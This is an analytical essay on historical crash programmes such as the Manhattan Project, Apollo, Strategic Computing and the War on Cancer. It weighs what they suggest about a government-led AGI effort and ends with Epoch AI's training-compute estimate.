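This redundancy proved essential, because by the summer of 1944 neither of the big uranium plants was working as planned. The electromagnetic plant broke down repeatedly, and the diffusion plant still had no satisfactory barrier. Groves turned to a fifth method, thermal diffusion, which the uranium committee had dismissed in 1940 but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but its product could feed the electromagnetic plant, so Groves gave a contractor 90 days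 to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation. The managers eventually ran the methods in series, each at the level of enrichment where it was most efficient. The thermal plant accounted for about 1 per cent of the project's cost, compared with about a quarter for each of the other two plants.

The programme funded several methods but abandoned the best one, the centrifuge. It found another method that worked in time but was enormously expensive, while centrifuges could have been far cheaper. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

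Parallel approaches also protected the Americans from mistakes. German researchers wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, perhaps because their samples were impure. They never corrected the error, so they had to depend on heavy water, which was scarce and which the Allies repeatedly destroyed. British researchers made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them.

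### Overlapping the serial steps

Groves could not remove the serial steps, so he started later ones before earlier ones had finished. On 1 December 1942, he told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plant, one day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Builders at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, worked from designs that everyone expected to change.

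The project also built full-sized uranium plants without testing pilot plants first, so engineers found faults in the factories that they would normally have found in a small trial. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first set of electromagnetic separators because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited its magnets. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Skipping the pilot stage may still have saved time overall, but repairs used up some of the time gained.

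DuPont insisted on building a smaller plutonium reactor at Oak Ridge before the full-sized ones at Hanford, in Washington State. Los Alamos had planned a "gun" bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. But plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor contained a second isotope, plutonium-240, which would start the reaction too early and melt the two pieces before they came together. A later chapter of *The Manhattan Project* records that Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. Without the smaller reactor, the laboratory would probably have discovered the problem only when Hanford delivered its first plutonium in early 1945.

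The alternative was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea, but managers had given it a low priority because the gun looked so simple, according to the Department of Energy's online history. The group's work gave the laboratory a starting point when Oppenheimer reorganised it around implosion, with one new division to design the bomb and another to develop the explosives. The laboratory successfully tested a device a year later.

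Luck also played a part. Ord doubts that implosion would have worked in time without the expertise of John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that if the project's leaders had understood the plutonium problem earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium. By the time they found out, they had almost finished the reactors, which gave them a strong reason to persist.

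### What the money and the priority bought

Two days after the Army appointed him, Groves had secured a higher priority rating for materials. Copper was too scarce for the electromagnets, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. But a higher rating could not help Groves get parts that nobody had yet made, and shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators continued to threaten his deadlines.

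Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked in June 1944 at about 125,000 people, roughly one in 500 American workers. By the end of the war the government had spent $1.83 billion by Ord's count, equal to nine days of US war spending. Construction accounted for about two-thirds of the cost, and research, including all of Los Alamos, for about 8 per cent.

That division helps explain why the project avoided much of the rise in researchers' pay that Goolsbee describes. Construction workers and factory equipment were easier to get than nuclear physicists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part. Ord thinks no country could have gained many more elite scientists before the war ended, whatever it paid.

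### How much sooner did the bomb arrive?

The time saved depends mainly on when the United States would otherwise have made a serious start. If it had started in 1946 and taken three years, as it did during the war, it would have had a bomb in 1949. If it had taken as long as Britain, which decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, it would have had one in late 1951. The programme therefore saved about four to six years compared with a prompt peacetime start.

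The British comparison may be too optimistic, because Britain already knew that a bomb was possible and had sent scientists to the wartime project. A peacetime Congress without that knowledge might have refused to pay for the factories. The crash programme would then have saved more time, but nobody can say how much more.

Starting earlier would probably have gained less. The government could have made its major commitment about 14 months earlier, when it received the MAUD report in July 1941. Before that report it lacked a credible design, and nobody had identified plutonium until early 1941. Popp and Reed suggest in an abstract that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs during the war, but only if it had launched an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940. German scientists never understood the bomb well enough to justify such a project.

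Once the programme was under way, its leaders forecast the date quite well. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, told Roosevelt that the first bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The plutonium design was tested in July 1945. Ord sees further evidence of good scheduling in the uranium and plutonium bombs being "finished" only three days apart, but he is using the dates they were dropped, three weeks after the plutonium test.

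### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, for about 15 minutes, and none into orbit. But a landing did not need a new scientific principle. Physicists had long known how to calculate a path to the Moon, and engineers had been flying large liquid-fuelled rockets since the Second World War. NASA had considered a crewed landing as early as 1959 and had begun concept studies in 1960. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, this preparation let NASA answer quickly when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether America could beat the Soviets to the Moon.

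NASA still had to develop a much larger rocket, the Saturn V, and a vehicle that could land on the Moon and take off again. Astronauts had to learn to dock two spacecraft in orbit. Scientists knew so little about the lunar surface that some feared a lander would sink into it. NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to photograph the Moon and test landing on it, as Dreier recounts in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026).

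Apollo relied less on competing designs than the Manhattan Project did. In 1962 NASA chose one way to reach the Moon and built the programme around it. A small lander would separate from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. The main uncertainty was whether a very large number of parts would all work on the same flight, and a second rocket programme would have done little to settle that. But NASA did overlap steps it could have done in sequence. On the first Saturn V flight, in 1967, it tested all three stages together instead of adding them one flight at a time.

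Annual funding rose about tenfold in the first few years, to a peak of roughly $42 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, and contractors employed many more. NASA also spent more than $2.2 billion over the decade enlarging its facilities, 90 per cent of it before 1966, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Total spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. The Planetary Society argues that this early money let engineers deal with hard problems before they caused delays, and that most later NASA programmes lacked it and missed their schedules.

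Apollo may have saved only a few years compared with NASA's long-range plan of 1959, which put a crewed landing some time after 1970. A comparison with Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, gives a second, rough estimate. Dreier projects that Artemis will have cost $105 billion by its planned first landing in 2028, 11 years after it began. Apollo cost about $290 billion and took eight years from Kennedy's speech. Artemis can use existing infrastructure and a commercial space industry, but it began with less urgency and a fairly flat budget, so the three-year difference does not measure the effect of money alone.

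The other comparison is with no programme at all. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, no company was trying to, and nobody has been back since 1972. By that comparison, Apollo brought the first landing forward by more than half a century.

### How large were these programmes?

Chessen and Martell put spending on each programme at 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and Levin and Maas give the same figure for the peak years. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also gives 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project but 0.8 per cent for the Apollo period. In today's economy, 0.4 per cent is about $122 billion a year and 0.8 per cent is about $244 billion, so the size of an AGI budget based on Apollo depends on which figure is right.

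The difference arises mainly because Berg and Ho count all of NASA. Stine counts Apollo separately and finds that it received $3.0 billion in 1966, or 0.4 per cent of GDP, out of NASA's $4.5 billion. Her total for NASA is also lower than the $5.175 billion in the official *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, probably because it leaves out construction and staff costs. The share also varies a little with the year chosen, since the official budget was slightly higher in 1965, at $5.25 billion, and with whether one counts the money Congress approved or the money NASA spent.

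| What the figure counts | Peak-period spending | Approximate share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 (Ord) | $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone, 1966 (Stine) | $3.0 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA, narrower total, 1966 (Stine) | $4.5 billion | 0.6% |
| NASA, full budget, 1965 (official report) | $5.25 billion | 0.7% |
| NASA at its peak (Berg and Ho) | not stated | 0.8% |

Estimates of the share of federal spending differ in the same way. Stine gives 2.2 per cent for Apollo at its peak, while The Space Report's *Space Data Insights* gives more than 4 per cent for all of NASA in 1964 and 1965.

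The figure of 0.4 per cent is therefore right for Apollo, though it may be slightly low, because Stine puts the programme's total at $19.4 billion and The Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion, including ground facilities, salaries and overheads. Stine also dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, which conflicts with Ord's figures, where about half of the spending was in 1944.

### The Soviet bomb

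The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, after learning that a bomb worked and obtaining detailed information about how to build one. Ord treats these as separate advantages.

Before 1945 a government could not know whether building an atomic bomb would take a few years or several decades. If it spent too little, it would lose the money and get nothing. Hiroshima removed that risk, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme. A state can commit far more confidently once another state has succeeded.

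Spies supplied the technical information. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had thought this impossible because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. After the report, they quickly worked out the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced through that material. Spies also told them about plutonium, and in 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a very detailed description of the implosion bomb.

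Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The two-year figure rests mainly on plutonium, which Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned about from an official American report in August 1945. But learning about plutonium two years earlier did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by two years, because in 1943 the programme had only about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of the roughly 50 tonnes of uranium that a graphite reactor needed.

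The Soviet programme was still short of uranium after the war. Igor Kurchatov, its head, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, which matches the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, while the United States had taken three years to build a working bomb after making its major commitment. The Soviet Union knew what had worked for the Americans but was no faster, because it still had to find the ore and build the factories.

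Copying still helped the Soviets avoid many of the dead ends that the Americans had paid to explore. But knowledge was less useful without a comparable commitment of money and industry. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which determined the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA, is a useful comparison for AI because a private company competed with it. The project ran from 1990 to 2003, was much smaller and slower than the other programmes, and had no military urgency.

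The Human Genome Project was easy to divide, since laboratories could sequence different stretches of DNA at the same time. But in 1990 sequencing was too expensive to do on the scale required, so the project spent much of its first half mapping the genome and improving its methods. By 1998 it had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. The cost of sequencing each letter fell from several dollars at the start to less than ten cents by the end, and spending most of the money in the first few years would have bought far less sequence. When a technology is becoming cheaper this quickly, a government that develops better tools first and expands later may finish almost as soon as one that expands immediately.

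In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within about three years. It broke the whole genome into small fragments, read them and used computers to reassemble them. The public Human Genome Project responded by bringing its target forward from 2005 to 2003. In June 2000 the two sides announced working drafts together.

The public programme therefore saved little or no time on the first draft compared with Celera. But Celera used the public project's data, which anyone could download, and relied on methods that public money had helped to develop. Without the public effort, the company would probably have started later or taken longer. The project also shows that a private rival can speed up a state programme, so a government that absorbed all its competitors might lose some of the pressure on its own managers to work quickly.

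### Contracts and their longer effects

During the Second World War the US government also ran a broader research programme that left scientists in their existing institutions. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in today's money. They covered many technologies, including radar, early computing and mass-produced penicillin, as well as the early work on fission.

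*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examines how this spending affected American invention after the war. It groups patents by county and technology, and compares groups with a large share of OSRD-funded patents in the 1940s with groups that had few or none. Patenting had followed similar trends in both before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded groups were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. A doubling of OSRD's share of a group's patents was associated with 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970.

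Gross and Sampat find that continued government funding helped but cannot explain most of this growth. New companies appeared, others moved in, and nearby inventors learned from one another. To test whether invention had merely moved around the country, they compared the United States with other countries. By 1970 American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting. The war had damaged many of those countries, but they reduce that problem by comparing funded with less-funded technologies within each country.

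Their results concern the decades after the war, so they do not show how much sooner any particular device arrived. They suggest that a government can mobilise research very quickly without merging laboratories. But OSRD had favourable conditions. The armed forces could describe what they needed and would use the results at once, and the federal government had funded very little outside research before the war. Such contracts would probably add less in a field where companies have already hired most of the experts and are working towards the same goal.

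Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used a similar method to study the space race in *Moonshot* (2025). They used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify places that received extra NASA spending for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. They found that research by NASA contractors raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 version as finding a large return on public research, but in the published version Kantor and Whalley conclude that the effects were about as large as those of other government spending. A government considering a similar programme for AGI should therefore justify it mainly by the goal itself rather than by its wider economic benefits.

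### What was in place before the money

Before governments committed large sums to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, scientists had identified the physical process that would make each goal possible and could show officials a plan. The MAUD report had described a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and NASA had studied lunar landings before Kennedy asked for one. The plans were wrong about many details, and the bomb plan was badly wrong about cost, but they were good enough to divide the work among teams.

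Large organisations were also ready to do the work, so neither programme had to build its whole staff of engineers and managers from scratch. Groves could hire DuPont, which knew how to scale laboratory chemistry up to factory production, and NASA could draw on an aerospace industry that already built missiles.

Stine points to two further advantages. Each programme had one clear goal, and the government was the customer, so the result did not have to be profitable. She contrasts both programmes with US energy research since the 1970s, which received $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than either of them. Officials wanted energy that was secure, clean and commercially competitive, and those aims sometimes conflicted. But energy research never received more than about 0.1 per cent of GDP in a year, so low annual funding may also have held it back.

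Even with all this in place, a programme can lack one essential idea. The Manhattan Project nearly did in July 1944, but it recovered because Neddermeyer's small group had already begun work on implosion.

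## Crash programmes that stalled for want of ideas

Several programmes after the Manhattan Project also had money and high priority, but began before anyone had thought of a method that would work.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American hydrogen bomb programme was held up for lack of an idea, and the delay can be dated. Edward Teller suggested the bomb in 1942, and physicists at Los Alamos worked on the theory throughout the 1940s. In autumn 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, Teller and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called for full-scale development. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort on moral and technical grounds, but President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead in January 1950.

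The only serious design at the time depended on calculations that Teller's group had finished in 1946. Bethe (1989), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, explains that no computer of the 1940s could handle the full problem, so the group had left out important factors. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam decided to check part of the work without a fast computer, and he and a colleague, Cornelius Everett, soon found that the 1946 results were wrong. That summer Ulam and Enrico Fermi found further difficulties, and by autumn Teller was proposing complicated fixes, none of which looked promising.

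On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam set out half of a new concept for a hydrogen bomb in a paper, and Teller found the other half within a month. Los Alamos finished the theoretical design in June 1952. On 1 November the United States tested the device, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The programme therefore spent a little over 13 months waiting for the idea and almost 20 months turning it into a working device. Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, considered the second stage as impressive as the laboratory's wartime work. But he told a government hearing (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*) that more people could not have sped up progress before early 1951, because they would have had no sound plan to work on.

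It is less clear whether the crash effort helped produce the idea. Ulam arrived at his contribution while studying fission weapons rather than working directly on the problem. Teller and Ulam had the concept before Los Alamos carried out its large thermonuclear experiment in May 1951, although popular accounts credited the experiment's success with inspiring it. Bethe compares the idea to the discovery of fission, which came from a field where nobody looking for nuclear energy would have thought to work.

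Bethe's account also contains evidence that the programme helped. Thinking about the design of the May experiment probably influenced Teller, and Bethe believes that sheer despair pushed him to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions. During 1950 the laboratory's Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35, so a larger team was ready to work on the idea. The programme probably made the idea somewhat more likely, and it clearly shortened the work that followed.

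Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, quotes a letter Bethe wrote two weeks after Truman's announcement that called the weapon morally wrong and unwise for national security. Bethe also admitted that he joined the work hoping to prove the bomb impossible. This gives some reason to doubt his opinion that extra staff would have been useless, but the dates of the failed calculations and the successful paper do not depend on that opinion.

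Some critics thought the United States had wasted the years from 1946 to 1949 by not trying harder to build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe replied that a bigger effort would have concentrated on the wrong design. The bomb also needed better fission weapons and faster computers, which were not ready until about 1951. Even if someone had thought of the new design earlier, these steps had to come first and would have used up much of the time gained. The Soviet Union, which had begun its own programme by 1949, did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955.

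### Strategic Computing

Levin and Maas mention the American Strategic Computing Initiative as an attempt to build intelligent machines too soon. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, ran it from 1983 to 1993. In its published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA aimed to create machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

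DARPA chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The vehicle was the most ambitious. DARPA imagined it planning its own route and travelling up to 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance, at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

The applications were partly a way to win funding. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, preferred to develop general technology and see what it made possible. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular products from uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them, and he won Washington's support for the programme.

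*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the plan of the same name, describes a scheduling problem in the vehicle programme. The university laboratories were supposed to develop vision methods for the contractor, Martin Marietta, to install. But DARPA signed most of the university contracts in 1985 and some in 1986, while Martin Marietta had to give its first public demonstration in May 1985. DARPA had added that demonstration at short notice, setting it for six months before the first one originally scheduled.

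The contractor bought standard parts and met the deadline. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and the rules allowed it to drive up to a quarter of the route without using its camera. DARPA said it was still 100 times faster than any earlier self-driving vehicle. Six months later it passed a harder test, with a sharp bend and a junction.

Progress then became much harder. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and sunlight glinting off pebbles caused errors in the vision system, which could work one day and fail the next. One method of finding the road worked only on flat ground. Another worked on hills but failed on bends, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Because another demonstration was always approaching, the engineers concentrated on passing it. They had little time to test the universities' riskier methods,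 although the vehicle was meant to be a test bed for them.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University responded by building their own vehicle, Navlab, from a commercial van. At first it moved at only ten centimetres a second, but the researchers could experiment without worrying that a failure would embarrass DARPA in front of Congress. DARPA eventually cancelled the Martin Marietta vehicle, while Navlab and its successors continued for years.

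### What a billion dollars bought

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing without achieving the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the pilot's assistant, though some components proved useful. The naval project was more successful and gave the Navy two planning systems. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their targets. Some people said that DART, a logistics program added later, was so valuable in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.

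The programme also helped to prove that computers with very large numbers of processors could work. But most AI software of the time consisted of steps that had to run in order, so programmers could not easily spread it across them. DARPA gradually turned to high-performance computing for its own sake. Jonathan Bowen points out in his review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent its money on networks instead.

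Historians disagree about why Strategic Computing missed its main goal. Roland and Shiman mainly blame a failure to connect the programme's parts. DARPA managers tried at least eight ways of running the programme, most of its original leaders left in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. An article in War on the Rocks says computing power was the key limit on AI before the programme began. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

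A modern comparison supports both the computing explanation and the view that the field was not ready. In 2012 the program AlexNet persuaded many researchers that neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, were the best way to recognise images. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The most powerful conventional computers that DARPA mentioned in 1983 ran at up to 40 million instructions a second. Counting each instruction as one operation, such a computer would have needed about 400 years to train AlexNet. A computer that met DARPA's highest target for the vehicle, 100 billion instructions a second, would have needed about two months.

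Better computers would therefore have helped enormously, but researchers also needed a large collection of labelled photographs and better training methods, which came later. Interest in neural networks revived during the programme, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small one to steer Navlab. The approach was promising, but nobody could yet know how much it could achieve. More money for it might have sped up AI, though DARPA would first have had to choose it over the rule-based methods that most experts preferred.

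### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Strategic Computing was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982. The machines were to follow four earlier generations, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that the project's announcement in 1981 set off a worldwide AI race that lasted more than a decade. Britain also responded, with the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990.

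The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They planned to build multiprocessor machines that could perform at least 100 million logical inferences a second, about a thousand times as many as existing systems could. They hoped these machines would converse in ordinary language and translate between Japanese and English. The work had three phases: developing the basic components, building small systems, and combining them in a full prototype.

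The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen over the decade (roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates), well under half of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. By 1992 the researchers had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had roughly reached the lower end of their speed target. They had also written an operating system and a new programming language, and gave the software away. But the machines could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and almost nobody bought them.

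Part of the problem was competition from ordinary computers. Manufacturers sold standard microprocessors in large numbers and improved them every year, so a cheap workstation could soon match a specialised machine that had taken years to design. The more basic problem was that the project's measurable target mattered much less than its managers had expected. The project met the target, but fast logical inference did not give a computer the everyday knowledge it needed to understand language.

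It is harder to say whether the project met its own goals, because accounts of those goals differ. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in his 1983 *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that he thought Japan wanted to stop copying foreign science and produce its own. The project was open to foreigners and planned no commercial products. It clearly failed as a challenge to American industry, but did better at training Japanese researchers and giving them a share of basic science.

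### The War on Cancer

The American campaign against cancer had an even clearer deadline. In December 1969 a group led by the health campaigner Mary Lasker took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that the country could cure cancer, and suggesting it do so by 1976, its 200th birthday. Nixon compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon, and signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971.

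Congress raised the National Cancer Institute's annual budget from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976, more than doubling it after inflation. The campaigners had some reason for optimism, because doctors had begun to cure many children with leukaemia by combining drugs. But cancer is a large group of diseases, and in 1971 nobody knew which changes in a cell caused most of them. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

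The deadline passed without a general cure. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in the mid-1970s to 215 in 1991. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith concluded that the country was losing the war, and argued for more effort on prevention. Since 1991 the death rate has fallen by about a third.

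Both the rise and the fall are poor measures of the research's success. Lung cancer usually develops decades after people start smoking, so many of those who died of it in the 1980s had started long before the act. Much of the fall came from people giving up cigarettes, though better treatment and earlier detection also helped.

Defenders of the programme point to its basic research. The institute spent heavily looking for viruses that cause human cancer and found few, but the search gave biologists tools for studying genes. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. This helped convince researchers that cancer often begins with damage to a person's own genes. Drugs aimed at particular genetic faults followed, including trastuzumab for breast cancer in 1998 and imatinib for a form of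 leukaemia in 2001. Research on such viruses also helped scientists identify HIV quickly in the early 1980s.

This is a good defence of the spending but not of the deadline, which passed more than 20 years before the most important drugs arrived. We also cannot credit the act with all of the basic research, because the government already funded cell biology and would have continued to. Some of the crucial work came before the act, including the 1970 discovery of an enzyme that lets certain viruses copy themselves into a cell's DNA. The extra money probably brought the new drugs forward, but nobody knows by how much.

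### Fusion power

Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s, but the United States never funded the crash programme that it put into law, so fusion's slow progress doesn't show that a crash programme stalled for want of ideas. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 called for a demonstration power plant around the year 2000. Congress estimated the cost at about $20 billion over 20 years and wanted annual funding to double within seven years. Instead, the budget soon began to shrink, and by the late 1990s it was well under half its 1980 level after inflation.

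In 1976 government planners sketched several schedules for a fusion power plant, each based on a different budget. With the largest budget, they expected a demonstration plant by about 1990. With roughly constant funding, they expected never to build one. Actual funding in later years fell below even the constant level.

One could therefore blame the missed date entirely on money. Fusion researchers made rapid progress when they could build larger machines. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Governments first discussed the next big step, the international reactor ITER, in 1985 but did not agree on a site until 2005.

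There is also evidence that the researchers lacked important ideas in 1980. Heat was escaping from the hot gas much faster than theory predicted, and nobody fully understood why. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly found a way of running its machine that roughly doubled how long the gas held its heat, and designers have relied on it ever since. The much stronger magnets now possible use a class of materials that physicists discovered only in 1986.

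A fully funded programme would probably have made some of these discoveries sooner. It might also have spent billions on a demonstration plant with a poor design. Because the money never came, we don't know whether the 1980 schedule was realistic, and fusion is not proof that crash programmes fail.

### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Politicians who want a crash programme rarely mention these cases, except perhaps the hydrogen bomb, partly because agencies have little interest in publicising their failures. Roland and Shiman describe how DARPA let Strategic Computing fade away, moved its computer research under a new name, and left the programme out of the successes it presented to Congress at budget time. Government auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an explanation.

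Roland and Shiman suggest that about 85 per cent of DARPA's projects may fail. That may be an acceptable record for an agency that deliberately takes on projects that are unlikely to succeed. But someone who knew only the projects that DARPA advertises would greatly overestimate the next one's chance of success. Comparisons between AGI and the Manhattan Project have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of the large programmes that governments have tried.

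Choosing a group of failures introduces the opposite bias. All the programmes in such a group faced an unsolved scientific problem, but that doesn't establish why they stalled, because the Manhattan Project also faced unsolved problems and solved them. We would need to know how often programmes with similar gaps succeed, which we can't estimate from so few cases.

Success is also harder to judge for Strategic Computing than for a bomb project. A test shows whether a bomb works, but DARPA wanted a "broad base" of machine intelligence, a goal so loose that observers can disagree about whether the programme succeeded. Members of Congress who saw it mainly as an answer to Japan could be satisfied, because the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. However, Roland and Shiman note that even some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had already been heading in the wrong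 direction.

If Truman had cancelled the hydrogen bomb programme in January 1951, historians would probably remember it as lacking an essential idea. Two months later, Teller and Ulam had half of that idea. People often decide only after a programme has ended that it was limited by a lack of ideas, and that judgement may hide other causes, such as slow computers or bad management.

### What planners could have known at the start

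Some of the doubts, however, were known in advance. In 1949 Truman's advisers knew that nobody had done the full calculations for the hydrogen bomb. Bethe blames Teller for leading the country into a large programme based on work he must have known was very incomplete, though not for the errors of 1946. Spiegelman's warning about cancer was public before Nixon signed the act. Unger (1987) criticised the Japanese project in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* when it was halfway through.

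DARPA also published the technical advances it needed. The self-driving vehicle required software that applied rules at least 70 times as fast as existing systems, and vision computers at least 250 times as fast as the best conventional machines. The computers also had to be much smaller and use far less power. DARPA calculated these requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments, so it assumed the same methods would work outdoors if they ran fast enough. That assumption soon proved wrong, because the methods could not cope with sunlight and shadows.

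Hardware was more likely to succeed than software because engineers had a long record of making chips faster and could measure each improvement. They had no similar record of improving a computer's understanding of a landscape. Levin and Maas list being able to predict progress from spending as one sign of readiness, but this helps only if planners measure the right thing. The Fifth Generation researchers could measure the rate of logical inferences very precisely, but increasing it brought them little closer to a machine that understood language.

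Expert opinion was a less reliable guide. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls that several branches of AI showed great promise in the early 1980s. DARPA thought that vision, speech, language and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) were advanced enough to use early in the programme. The work on speech and language met its goals, but vision and expert systems became the programme's two greatest disappointments. Critics can be wrong too, as many physicists were when they doubted that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

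A government with such mixed evidence has options between a crash programme and doing nothing. In the 1954 essay Bethe suggested that Truman could have expanded theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb while postponing major work on hardware, and thought this would have caused no delay. It would also have exposed the bad calculations before Los Alamos spent much of its effort on a test that most of its scientists came to consider irrelevant. The approach works less well when theory alone cannot settle the question, as with the self-driving vehicle, where researchers had to test their software outdoors to find its faults. Even then they could learn a great deal from a slow van before paying for an eight-ton vehicle and inviting the press.

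## What a state could add to today's AI companies, and what a takeover would cost

Governments paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. AI companies already spend more each year than either programme would cost at today's scale, so a state that matched those programmes' budgets would change much less than government funding did in 1942 or 1961. To do more, it would have to supply something the companies cannot get themselves, without driving away the researchers and investors they depend on.

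### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would pool the companies' computing resources and spend $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share they say NASA received at its peak.

Their calculation starts with the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs. They set aside a fifth of the budget for things other than hardware. They also assumed that chips would give 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so three years of equal spending would buy 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year's spending alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²). Together, the programme's chips would then perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

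Training with less precise numbers doubles that speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assumed that only 40 per cent of the capacity would do useful work. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives

1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho thought it would put the country about two years ahead of schedule.

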